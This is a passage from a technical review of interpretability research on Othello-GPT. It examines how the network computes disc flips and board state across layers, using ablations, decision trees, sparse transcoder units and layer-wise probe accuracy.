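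The test therefore counts against only a fairly narrow claim, that the early-layer neurons that are more active on average when an exact line rule holds are enough to reproduce the changes in the flipped probe while all other neurons stay at their averages. It doesn't count against L1N1411 as Maar describes it, or against crude rules that work only in large numbers.

It is still odd that keeping the rule neurons didn't improve the score at all. If they could produce even a fifth of the flips by themselves, the score should have risen above the baseline. Clean cases like L1N1411 may be very rare, the kept neurons may do as much harm in some positions as good in others, or the experiment may have a bug. Maar doesn't say whether he ablated one layer at a time. If he ablated them all in the same run, every layer after the first also received damaged input. He suggests repeating the experiment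 on a single disc or rule and looking at the cases that fail.

### Decision trees on single neurons

Maar started from rules and looked for neurons that follow them, while Singh and colleagues looked for a rule that fits each neuron. They used decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, where each question depends on the previous answers. The questions could concern 320 facts: whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty (192), which square the latest move occupied (64) and which discs it flipped (64). They limited each tree to four questions in a row and trained the trees on 6,000 games.

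They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\hat a_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}$$

Here *a* is the neuron's activation at one move, *â* is the tree's prediction and *ā* is the neuron's average activation. R² is 1 for a perfect tree and 0 for one that always predicts the average. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R² above 0.7. Most neurons with a good fit were in layers 5 and 6, which deal largely with legal moves. The fit was weaker in layers 0 to 4. Singh and colleagues believe these layers build up the board in a more distributed way.

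They then substituted the trees for the neurons with an R² above 0.7, in one series starting from the first layers and in another from the last, leaving out layer 7 in both. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its probabilities changed little. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their averages, performance dropped sharply, most in layers 5 and 6.

This evidence is weaker for the early layers than it may seem, because the replacement affected only neurons that already had a good tree, and most of the early neurons kept working as before. The experiment also scores legal moves, not flips. It shows that the trees capture what the replaced neurons contribute to predicting legal moves, but those neurons may not be the ones that flip discs.

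A poor fit, on the other hand, doesn't prove that a neuron follows no rule. The trees use the true board, while an early neuron receives only a draft of it. At the error rates estimated earlier for the end of layer 0, a neuron that needs three correct colours receives all three about 61% of the time. If it applies its rule perfectly to the draft, is rarely active, and has as many false alarms as misses, its activity has a correlation of about 0.61 with the rule applied to the true board. That gives an R² of about 0.37, far below the cut-off of 0.7. However, Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the probes' readings of the board, and those did about equally well. Errors in the draft therefore probably don't fully explain the poor fits, though the comparison doesn't examine the early layers separately.

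Four questions are also too few for many flips. The new disc and the anchor take one question each, so a run of two uses all four and a run of three needs five. Of the 960 patterns, 428 (45%) have runs of three or more. Singh and colleagues mention this limit, using a rule with five joint conditions as their example.

Decision trees that take the list of flipped discs as input can identify neurons connected with flips, but they can't show how the network works out which discs flip. The board inputs describe the position after the move, so only the flipped-disc inputs show that the captured discs were "mine" before it. Suppose one neuron checks a whole line to determine whether D3 flips, while another only reads a flip signal that an earlier layer has written. A tree that tests only whether D3 flipped could fit either neuron with a high R². To show how the network computes flips, the trees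 would need the board from before the move and the latest move as inputs, without the list of flipped discs.

Singh and colleagues don't try to answer Maar's question. They treat his work as outside their scope because they describe it as being about global "flip" circuits that are not based on rules. That description fits his previous-colour circuit, but the flipping rules he tested were as local and explicit as the rules in a decision tree.

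Rule-like neurons have been tested directly for legal moves, but nobody seems to have published a matching test for flips. Switching off the neurons that detect a particular line cut the probability of the move which that line makes legal to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different line made the move legal. These figures exclude the squares next to the centre, where the effect was weaker. So even where rule-like neurons are most common, the network usually has other ways to reach the same prediction.

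### Decision trees on sparse units

In the six-layer network that plays on a 6 × 6 board, Zhang fitted decision trees to transcoder units rather than neurons, because one neuron can mix several functions. Each tree could use up to ten questions about some 700 facts, including the state of the board, the latest moves, the flipped squares and the directions in which discs flipped. The trees predict only whether a unit is active, and they are scored by F1, as the flipped probe was earlier.

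| Layer | Units analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

The thesis emphasises the steady fall from 58.1% to 1.8%, but under the looser standard (the last column, calculated from the thesis's counts), the share is lowest in layer 3 and then rises. That pattern fits better with Singh and colleagues' findings, since in both networks the units near the output are easier to describe than those in the middle. The network also completes the board in the middle layers, as its linear board probe improves from 79.0% after layer 0 to 98.0% after layer 4. In layers 1 to 4 together, only 207 of 2,529 units (8%) have a nearly perfect tree.

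Most of the very clean units in layer 0 have little to do with flipping. For example, one is active as long as nobody has played on either of two particular squares, and others detect the latest move.

The scores may also be too high. Zhang collected equal numbers of moves on which a unit was active and inactive, but in real games a unit is mostly inactive. In layer 4, the average unit is active on about 3.3% of moves. If the F1 scores come from the balanced samples, a tree that scores 0.90 with as many false alarms as misses would do much worse in real games. Over 1,000 moves, it would correctly identify about 30 of the 33 on which the unit is active, but produce about 97 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.37. A tree that scores 0.99 would still reach about 0.87. The stricter column is therefore safer to rely on.

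The thesis's only remark specifically about flips is that most of the unexplained units in layer 4 appear to compute flip directions and positions. This is an impression, not backed by a count or test. It is also a little puzzling, because the flipped squares and flip directions are among the facts the trees could use, so a unit that simply represented one of them would have been easy to explain. If the impression is right, these units must combine flips with other information or represent something not among those facts, such as an intermediate result from a line the network has only partly checked.

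Zhang's results with random forests, which combine 100 trees and can capture more complicated rules, also support the idea that some facts are missing. About 71% of the transcoder units had an F1 above 0.9 with both a single tree and a forest, and 13% reached it only with the forest. Another 13% reached it with neither, and these units were more common in deeper layers. Zhang concludes that the main obstacle is the choice of facts, not the simplicity of the trees.

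Mixed functions may also explain why Singh and colleagues got weaker fits, as the thesis argues, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Zhang used a different network and board, more than twice as many facts, deeper trees and a different measure of fit. Fitting the same trees to the neurons and the transcoder units of one network would isolate the effect.

Zhang's counterpart to Maar's experiment succeeded. Zhang removed the least active transcoder units, layer by layer, until accuracy on legal moves was about to fall below 99.5%. In layer 1, 205 of the 820 units that were ever active were enough. Of those 205, 185 had a tree with an F1 above 0.90, but only 38 had one above 0.99. So a layer can work with fairly few units, most of which follow a rule at least roughly. But Zhang chose which units to keep by how active they were, not by whether they matched a flipping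 rule, and the score was again accuracy on legal moves, not on flips. The experiment also kept the units instead of replacing them with their trees, so the units could still contribute whatever the trees miss.

### Heuristics or a parallel algorithm

Lin and colleagues' best guess in 2024 was that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of independent heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually right. They did not rule out that the network also learns a single compact algorithm.

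A reader replied in the comments that the internals of a fast parallel circuit would look much the same even if the circuit implemented an exact algorithm. The reader's example was a constant-depth adder, which adds two binary numbers of any length in a fixed number of steps.

On paper, people add from right to left and carry as they go. In 0111 + 0001 (7 + 1), the carry starts at the last digit and passes through two more before it reaches the fourth. The adder computes all carries at once:

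$$c_i=\bigvee_{j<i}\Big(g_j\wedge\bigwedge_{k=j+1}^{i-1}p_k\Big)$$

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and *c* is the carry into digit *i*. A carry starts at digit *j* if both numbers have a 1 there (*g*), and digit *k* passes it on if at least one of them has a 1 there (*p*). Each bracket is a separate check of one stretch of digits. An eight-digit adder needs 36 of these checks, and none of them looks like addition on its own.

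The comparison is closer than the comment spells out, because the flipping rule has the same form. After a move on *p*, the neighbouring disc in direction *d* flips if

$$\bigvee_{n=1}^{6}\Big([p+(n+1)d\in M]\wedge\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n}[p+kd\in O]\Big)$$

The anchor corresponds to the digit where a carry starts in addition, and each opponent disc corresponds to a digit that passes the carry on. A network that looks up whole patterns needs one neuron for each bracket. Its hundreds of local checks would together implement the rule exactly. Finding many local rules in Othello-GPT therefore does not show that it lacks an algorithm.

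The commenter proposes that a list of rules counts as an algorithm if a short program could generate it. Complexity theorists use a similar condition, called uniformity, for families of circuits that handle inputs of different sizes. A few lines of code can generate all 960 flipping patterns by looping over every square, direction and run length. A list with different conditions and omissions at each place on the board would need a much longer program.

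L1N421 is a problem for the adder comparison. An adder gives the right sum because every one of its checks is correct, but L1N421 pushed at least one disc the wrong way in seven of its 44 activations. An exact parallel algorithm would not need such a neuron, although the network could also contain an exact calculation. Lin and colleagues also saw the board probe's readings for individual squares go up and down from layer to layer, as they would expect if the network were adding up many fallible rules.

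One of Zhang's interventions provides similar evidence from the smaller network. Switching off the layer 1 unit whose rule combines flips with past moves and disc colours raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4% early in one game. The unit was therefore making the prediction worse in that position, as an imperfect rule sometimes would. This is only one position, though, and the unit may do something that helps at a later move.

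Maar takes his failed test as mild evidence against the view of Lin and colleagues, because it suggests that individual neurons don't implement interpretable rules. He adds that he tested only a very specific set of rules, which covered every combination of anchor, direction and run length, exactly as a short program would generate them. If the test is sound, it therefore counts at least as much against a clean lookup of whole patterns, with one neuron per rule, as against a bag of heuristics. The set did not include the rule that Lin and colleagues had found, which was based on occupied squares. The result is also consistent with a parallel algorithm that spreads each check over many neurons or builds it up over several layers.

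The decision tree results don't support one view over the other. A tree with an R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of a neuron's variation unexplained, and this could be because the neuron follows an approximate rule, follows a longer exact rule or has a second function. Zhang considers the results consistent with the heuristics view because early layers contain simple local rules while deeper layers are harder to describe. But many of the cleanest early neurons record exact facts, such as whether anyone has played on a square, and the model would need those facts under either view.

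The network's mistakes don't clearly show whether it uses heuristics or an exact rule. Lin and colleagues suggested that its rare illegal predictions could be unusual cases that the heuristics handle badly. Cao and colleagues have since found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Heuristics could cause this rise, since a fuller board offers more chances for one to fail. But an exact rule would also be hard to apply in only eight layers late in the game, when a disc's colour may depend on a longer chain of earlier flips.

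Lin and colleagues also wondered whether Othello-GPT is so large that it can memorise many heuristics, and whether a smaller network would have to find something more like an algorithm. The network in Zhang's thesis is smaller, with 512 neurons per layer, but it plays on a 6 × 6 board. By the same count as before, that board has 316 patterns that can occur in play, so one layer still has enough neurons for one per pattern. A network with too few neurons to give each pattern its own would be a better test.

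Two other studies from 2026 found shared structure in networks of this kind, though neither explains how the networks compute flips. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* shows that the 192 separate directions for the states of the squares can be rebuilt from one set of vectors for squares and another for colours. A probe built this way was still about 99% accurate with 57.5% of the parameters of the ordinary linear probes. The network's record of the board can therefore be described more compactly than as a list of unrelated directions, but this doesn't show that the flipping neurons can be too. If they can, the weights of a neuron for C2 to F5 should predict those of a neuron for C3 to F6, and nobody seems to have checked this.

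*MetaOthello* comes closer to the flipping rule itself. It includes a variant called NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a run. Runs of one or two discs flip as usual, so the games start to differ only when a player captures three or more. In a network trained on both games, one middle MLP layer (layer 3, counting from 0) writes information about which game is being played, mainly on the squares where the two rules give different results. Its output along the direction that separates the two possible states averaged 2.16 on those squares and about zero on others.

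That layer must therefore contain information about the effects of flipping long runs. But the study measured the layer's output as a whole and didn't trace it to individual neurons. Hundreds of separate rules for particular lines could produce the same result as one shared calculation.

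## The board is still being corrected in late layers

If early layers use rules that are often but not always right, later layers have to correct the mistakes. The readings of the board improve from layer to layer, but some of that improvement could have other causes.

### What counts as a correction

The reading of a square is corrected when it is wrong after one layer and right after a later one. If C4 is "yours" and the probability of "yours" rises from 0.6 to 0.95, that is not a correction, because the reading was already right.

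A probe can also fit late layers better than early ones. Lin and colleagues read every layer with a single probe trained at layer 6. If layer 1 stores the same fact in a slightly different direction, this probe may misread it there, and the network will then seem to correct a mistake it never made. They acknowledge that separate probes for each layer might have given somewhat different results.

Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by training a separate probe for each layer. They found that the probes' directions were similar across layers, so reading early layers with a late probe is probably not badly misleading. Separate probes could still become more accurate in later layers only because the information becomes easier to read linearly. But Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes, which are more flexible, also improved, misclassifying 11.3% of squares after layer 0 and 1.7% after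 layer 6.

Some wrong probe readings reflect unfinished updates rather than mistakes by the network. A probe reads a captured disc as "mine" until some layer flips it, and these readings count as errors when scored against the new board.

### Accuracy by layer

The table combines two measurements by Nanda and colleagues. The two middle columns are calculated from the accuracies they measured. For the last column, they converted the residual stream after each layer into move scores, as if no layers followed, and checked whether the highest-scoring move was legal.

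| After layer | Board accuracy | Wrong squares of 64 | Share of remaining errors removed | Top move illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 5.8 | | 21.5% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 3.3 | 43% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 1.8 | 46% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.1 | 39% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.6 | 41% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.4 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 0.3 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 0.3 | none | 0.1% |

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own network and got within 0.1 percentage points of these board accuracies at every layer, so the pattern doesn't depend on one training run.

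Layer 0 does more than record who placed each disc. The placement-only probe in *How High Is 0.6?* gets about 12 squares wrong, and the network has removed about half of those errors by the end of layer 0. Each of the next five layers removes around 40% of the remaining errors. One would expect a constant share if every layer performed much the same computation on better inputs, though other explanations could produce the same curve.

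Legal-move predictions improve at a different pace from the board. Layers 1 to 4 each remove between a quarter and two fifths of the remaining errors in the top move, while layers 5 to 7 each remove about 70% or more. The late layers therefore mainly improve move predictions, and the board improves by only about a third of a square after layer 4.

Probes read the board less accurately after the last layer than after the one before it. In the 6 × 6 network studied by Zhang, the linear probe's accuracy rises from 79.0% after layer 0 to 98.0% after layer 4, then falls to 96.8% after layer 5, the last. That is an average of 7.6, 0.7 and 1.2 wrong squares out of 36. Zhang suggests that the final layer begins to specialise in predicting moves and no longer keeps an accurate board. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues show a larger drop in accuracy, with errors rising from 1.7% to 4.6% in the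 last layer.

These are all net figures. The number of wrong squares falls by 2.5 between layers 0 and 1, but the layer might correct four squares and spoil 1.5 others. Only the readings of individual squares can show whether it does.

### Mistakes that later layers repair

The ups and downs that Lin and colleagues saw in the readings of individual squares may include such corrections, but the clearest examples are the seven games in which L1N421 pushes discs towards "yours" that should stay "mine". *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* records the readings of B4 and C4 in these games, and counts a reading as unclear unless one label has a probability above 0.8. Four of the readings of C4 are:

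| Game | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not given | yours | unclear | mine | |
| 12 | not given | not given | yours | unclear | mine |
| 39 | yours | unclear | unclear | mine | |
| 32 | unclear | unclear | unclear | mine | |

The case study follows nine squares in the seven games, because B4 was also "mine" in two of them. Six were confidently misclassified at some layer before being classified correctly. The other three were only unclear, so they aren't corrections in the strict sense. One square settled in layer 1, five in layer 3 and three in layer 4.

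None of the discs in the six confident mistakes flipped, so "mine" was the right label both before and after the move. The "yours" labels therefore can't be unfinished updates. At least in these games, later layers repaired errors.

L1N421 isn't responsible for all of them, because two of the squares already read "yours" in layer 0, before L1N421 could act. In game 47, C4 went from unclear to "mine" in layer 1, so other components must have outweighed L1N421 within that layer. The case study reports that the network takes longer than usual to settle on these squares, but gives no figures for the games in which the rule was right.

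Nobody has traced which components make the repairs. The repairs may not require a neuron that detects the mistake. The correct label was the same as the old one, so attention could restore it by copying the colour from earlier moves, as in Maar's previous-colour circuit.

Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the residual stream at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network eventually stopped reversing it. They edited only the latest position, so attention could still read the original colour from earlier positions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on how to define world models, gives this unedited information as the reason changing one layer works less well than changing several. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only if they edited enough layers.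 They suggest that later layers may draw on information from before the edit, or that the network may repair its own calculation.

This shows that the network can restore a disc after an outside change, but an artificial error may differ from the errors its own rules produce. Restoring an old colour is also easier than correcting a disc that the latest move should have flipped but no early rule did, because the network can't get that disc's new colour from earlier moves.

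### Why accuracy falls later in the game

Maar plotted the accuracy of the colour readings by layer and move number, leaving out empty squares. In each layer, the readings were very accurate up to some move and then became less accurate. Nanda and colleagues also saw board accuracy drop near the end of the game.

This would follow if each layer repeats the flipping work on the drafts from the layer before, because a colour at the end of a long chain of flips would need more layers. Let δ be the length of this chain for the disc on square *s* after move *t*:

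$$\delta_t(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if move } t \text{ placed the disc}\\ 1+\max_{r\in L}\delta_{t-1}(r) & \text{if move } t \text{ flipped the disc}\\ \delta_{t-1}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *L* contains the run and its anchor, and the four starting discs have δ = 0. In the earlier opening C3, C4, C5 (with columns counted from 0), White's C4 flips D4, and Black's C5 flips it back, with the starting disc on E3 as the anchor. If White then plays B4, both C4 and D4 flip. D4 has δ = 1 after its first flip, 2 after its second and 3 after its third.

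If a layer can add one link to the chain, layer 0 can get colours right up to δ = 1, layer 1 up to δ = 2, and so on. Early in the game, the first few layers can get most discs right. Later, more discs depend on long chains, so accuracy drops, and the drop should begin at a later move in each deeper layer. A game of 59 moves contains about 130 flips, or roughly two per disc, but δ can grow faster than that because each flipped disc inherits the longest chain on its line.

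The limit isn't strict, because a layer can get a colour right by chance or from a rough rule, and a method that needs several layers for one flip would fall behind sooner. Late positions may also be harder for other reasons, such as longer runs, which are rare in training. Maar's plot alone can't separate these causes.

Li and colleagues found a related delay when they sorted squares by how long each had been in its current state. Nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares whose state had lasted for some time, but not too long. The researchers conclude that there is a period of uncertainty before the network registers a change. Recently flipped discs would show such a delay if the network had not yet finished the calculations that determine their colours.

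### When a rule meets a disc that has already flipped

If several layers contain the same flipping rules, an earlier layer will often have flipped the discs before a later copy runs. Suppose C2 is the anchor on a diagonal, D3 and E4 are the run, and F5 is the latest move. Once layer 1 has changed D3 and E4 to "yours", a layer 2 neuron that requires both to be "mine" doesn't fire, so the discs stay flipped. Even if it did fire, it would only write "yours" again. A rule that swapped the labels instead would undo the flip in the next layer.

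A rule that ignores colour, like L1N421's, fires again on a disc that is already "yours" and pushes the reading further towards "yours", which raises confidence without correcting anything.

Partly flipped lines cause more trouble. If layer 1 has changed only E4, the pattern for a run of two no longer matches in layer 2, and D3 stays "mine". It could help to have a separate record that E4 flipped on this move, or for attention to first restore the old colours along the whole line. In Maar's example, layer 1's attention did restore the old colour of D3 before the MLP flipped the disc. If this happened in every layer, the MLP could recompute the flips each time, and the reading would swing from right to wrong and back within a single layer. A probe that reads the stream only at the end of each layer would miss these swings, so they wouldn't explain the fluctuations that Lin and colleagues saw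 between layers.

False flips can also spread. Suppose C2 is empty, so nothing on the diagonal should flip, but a crude rule marks D3 as "yours". D3 now looks like an anchor, and an exact rule in the next layer will flip E4 as well. Repeating the rules therefore improves the board only if something restores the old colours faster than new mistakes arise.

### Legal moves before a correct board

Singh and colleagues summarise earlier research as a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Lin and colleagues likewise found that the board is mostly final around layer 5 and that the last two layers decide the moves, but they saw no sharp boundary. After layer 0, when almost six squares are still wrong, the top move is already legal 78.5% of the time.

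For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly and the earliest layer at which the highest-scoring moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. In a growing share of late positions, the probe did not read the whole board correctly at any layer.

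Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict. If mistakes were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get the whole board right only 77% of the time. Nanda and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 90% of the board, and again with only the squares that make each legal move playable, and the trend remained. Using only those squares is a fairer test, but it leaves out the squares that make other moves illegal, which the network also has to judge.

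Late in the game, a network needs less information to predict the legal moves. Suppose five squares are empty and four of them are legal. A network that used only information about which squares were empty, and ranked those squares at random, would put the four legal moves on top one time in five. If all five were legal, it would always succeed. Nearly all the information about which squares are empty is available after the network's first attention step. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network might combine "empty" with other simple facts, such as whether the player's own discs surround the square.

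*othello gpt 0* (2025) describes another small Othello network, whose errors are consistent with an easier endgame. The network's top move was always legal for the first 11 moves and the last one, and its error rate peaked at 1.4% on the 27th move. But choosing a legal top move is an easy test, and Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the full-size network assigns to illegal moves keeps rising until the end of the game.

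The network still uses the board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs after move 30, the average number of errors against the altered board was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the edit. But Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked best early in the game and in the middle layers. They edited the position after one move to represent the board after a different move, then compared the predictions over 50 games. They suggest that the network may rely on "surface statistics" in late games.

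The two experiments are hard to compare because Nanda and colleagues changed one disc and applied the edit at several layers, while Hazineh and colleagues changed every square that differed between two boards, at a single layer. Information from unedited positions could have overridden the single-layer edit, especially late in the game, when the model has more earlier moves to draw on.

Hazineh and colleagues also found that edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted move, although the board probe was near its best there. A correction to the board in layer 6 or 7 may therefore come too late to help with the current move.

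### What the last MLP layer needs

Maar found something odd at the end of the network. He replaced the input to the last MLP layer with the sum of two parts, the residual stream as it stood after layer 0 and the output of layer 7's attention. This removed what layers 1 to 6 had written directly to the stream. On 1,024 games, the results were:

| | Normal network | With the replacement |
|---|---|---|
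| Illegal top move | 0.007% | 0.061% |
| F1 for legal moves | 0.993 | 0.961 |

With 59 predictions per game, that is about 4 illegal top moves in the normal network and 37 with the replacement. The F1 score shows more damage, falling from 99.3% to 96.1%.

Layers 1 to 6 may still be necessary, because layer 7's attention received its normal input, which includes everything those layers had computed at the current move and at earlier ones. Hazineh and colleagues classify about 23% of the heads in the last layer of their network as attending to one of the latest two moves. Such heads could carry the finished result from the current position into the attention output, so the last MLP layer could work without the board in the residual stream.

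The information the heads carry is unknown. They might pass on the colours of the discs, or scores that layers 5 and 6 have already computed for the possible moves. The second possibility fits the measurements better, since the top move is legal 99.6% of the time before layer 7.

Maar also tried mean-ablating layers 3, 4 and 5 early in the game and layers 1 and 2 late in the game, but performance was not as good. If layers 3 to 5 only corrected the board, removing them early in the game, when computing the board takes fewer layers, should have done little harm. They probably also help compute legal moves, although replacing a whole layer's output with its average may disrupt later layers for other reasons.

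### Repair, staged computation or a partial board

A network that worked strictly in stages would leave a disc's colour undecided until it had the inputs to compute it. The probe would still assign a label, often the wrong one. Many errors in the early layers could arise this way, so the fall from 5.8 wrong squares to 0.3 isn't a count of repaired mistakes. Confident wrong readings are better evidence of repair, but the case study reports only six, all from games chosen because L1N421 had misfired.

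The two accounts can both be true. When a disc's colour depends on a long chain of flips, it takes several layers to compute, and rough rules may give the disc a provisional colour in the meantime. Nanda and colleagues call the gradual improvement iterative refinement, a term that covers both accounts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* compares the process to scratch paper, on which some layers fill in details while others already use what is there. Under this description, the network can start to predict moves before any single layer contains a finished board.

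The network may also not need to finish correcting every square. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how models extrapolate when they learn new tasks, and found that an Othello model often recovers only "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves. Those results concern new tasks rather than board probe readings. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* provides more direct evidence. In its six-layer network, probes were less accurate on squares that did not affect the next legal moves. The paper also estimated how strongly training had pushed the network to represent each kind of square. The 95% interval was 12.1 to 19.1 for squares that affected the next legal moves and 4.4 to 10.1 for the others.

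A disc that doesn't matter now may matter a few moves later, so tracking it can still help the network predict those moves. This benefit shrinks as the game nears its end and fewer moves remain to predict. If the network's board is less accurate in the last moves, the network may have too few layers to compute it accurately, or training may never have rewarded that accuracy. Nanda and colleagues leave both possibilities open.
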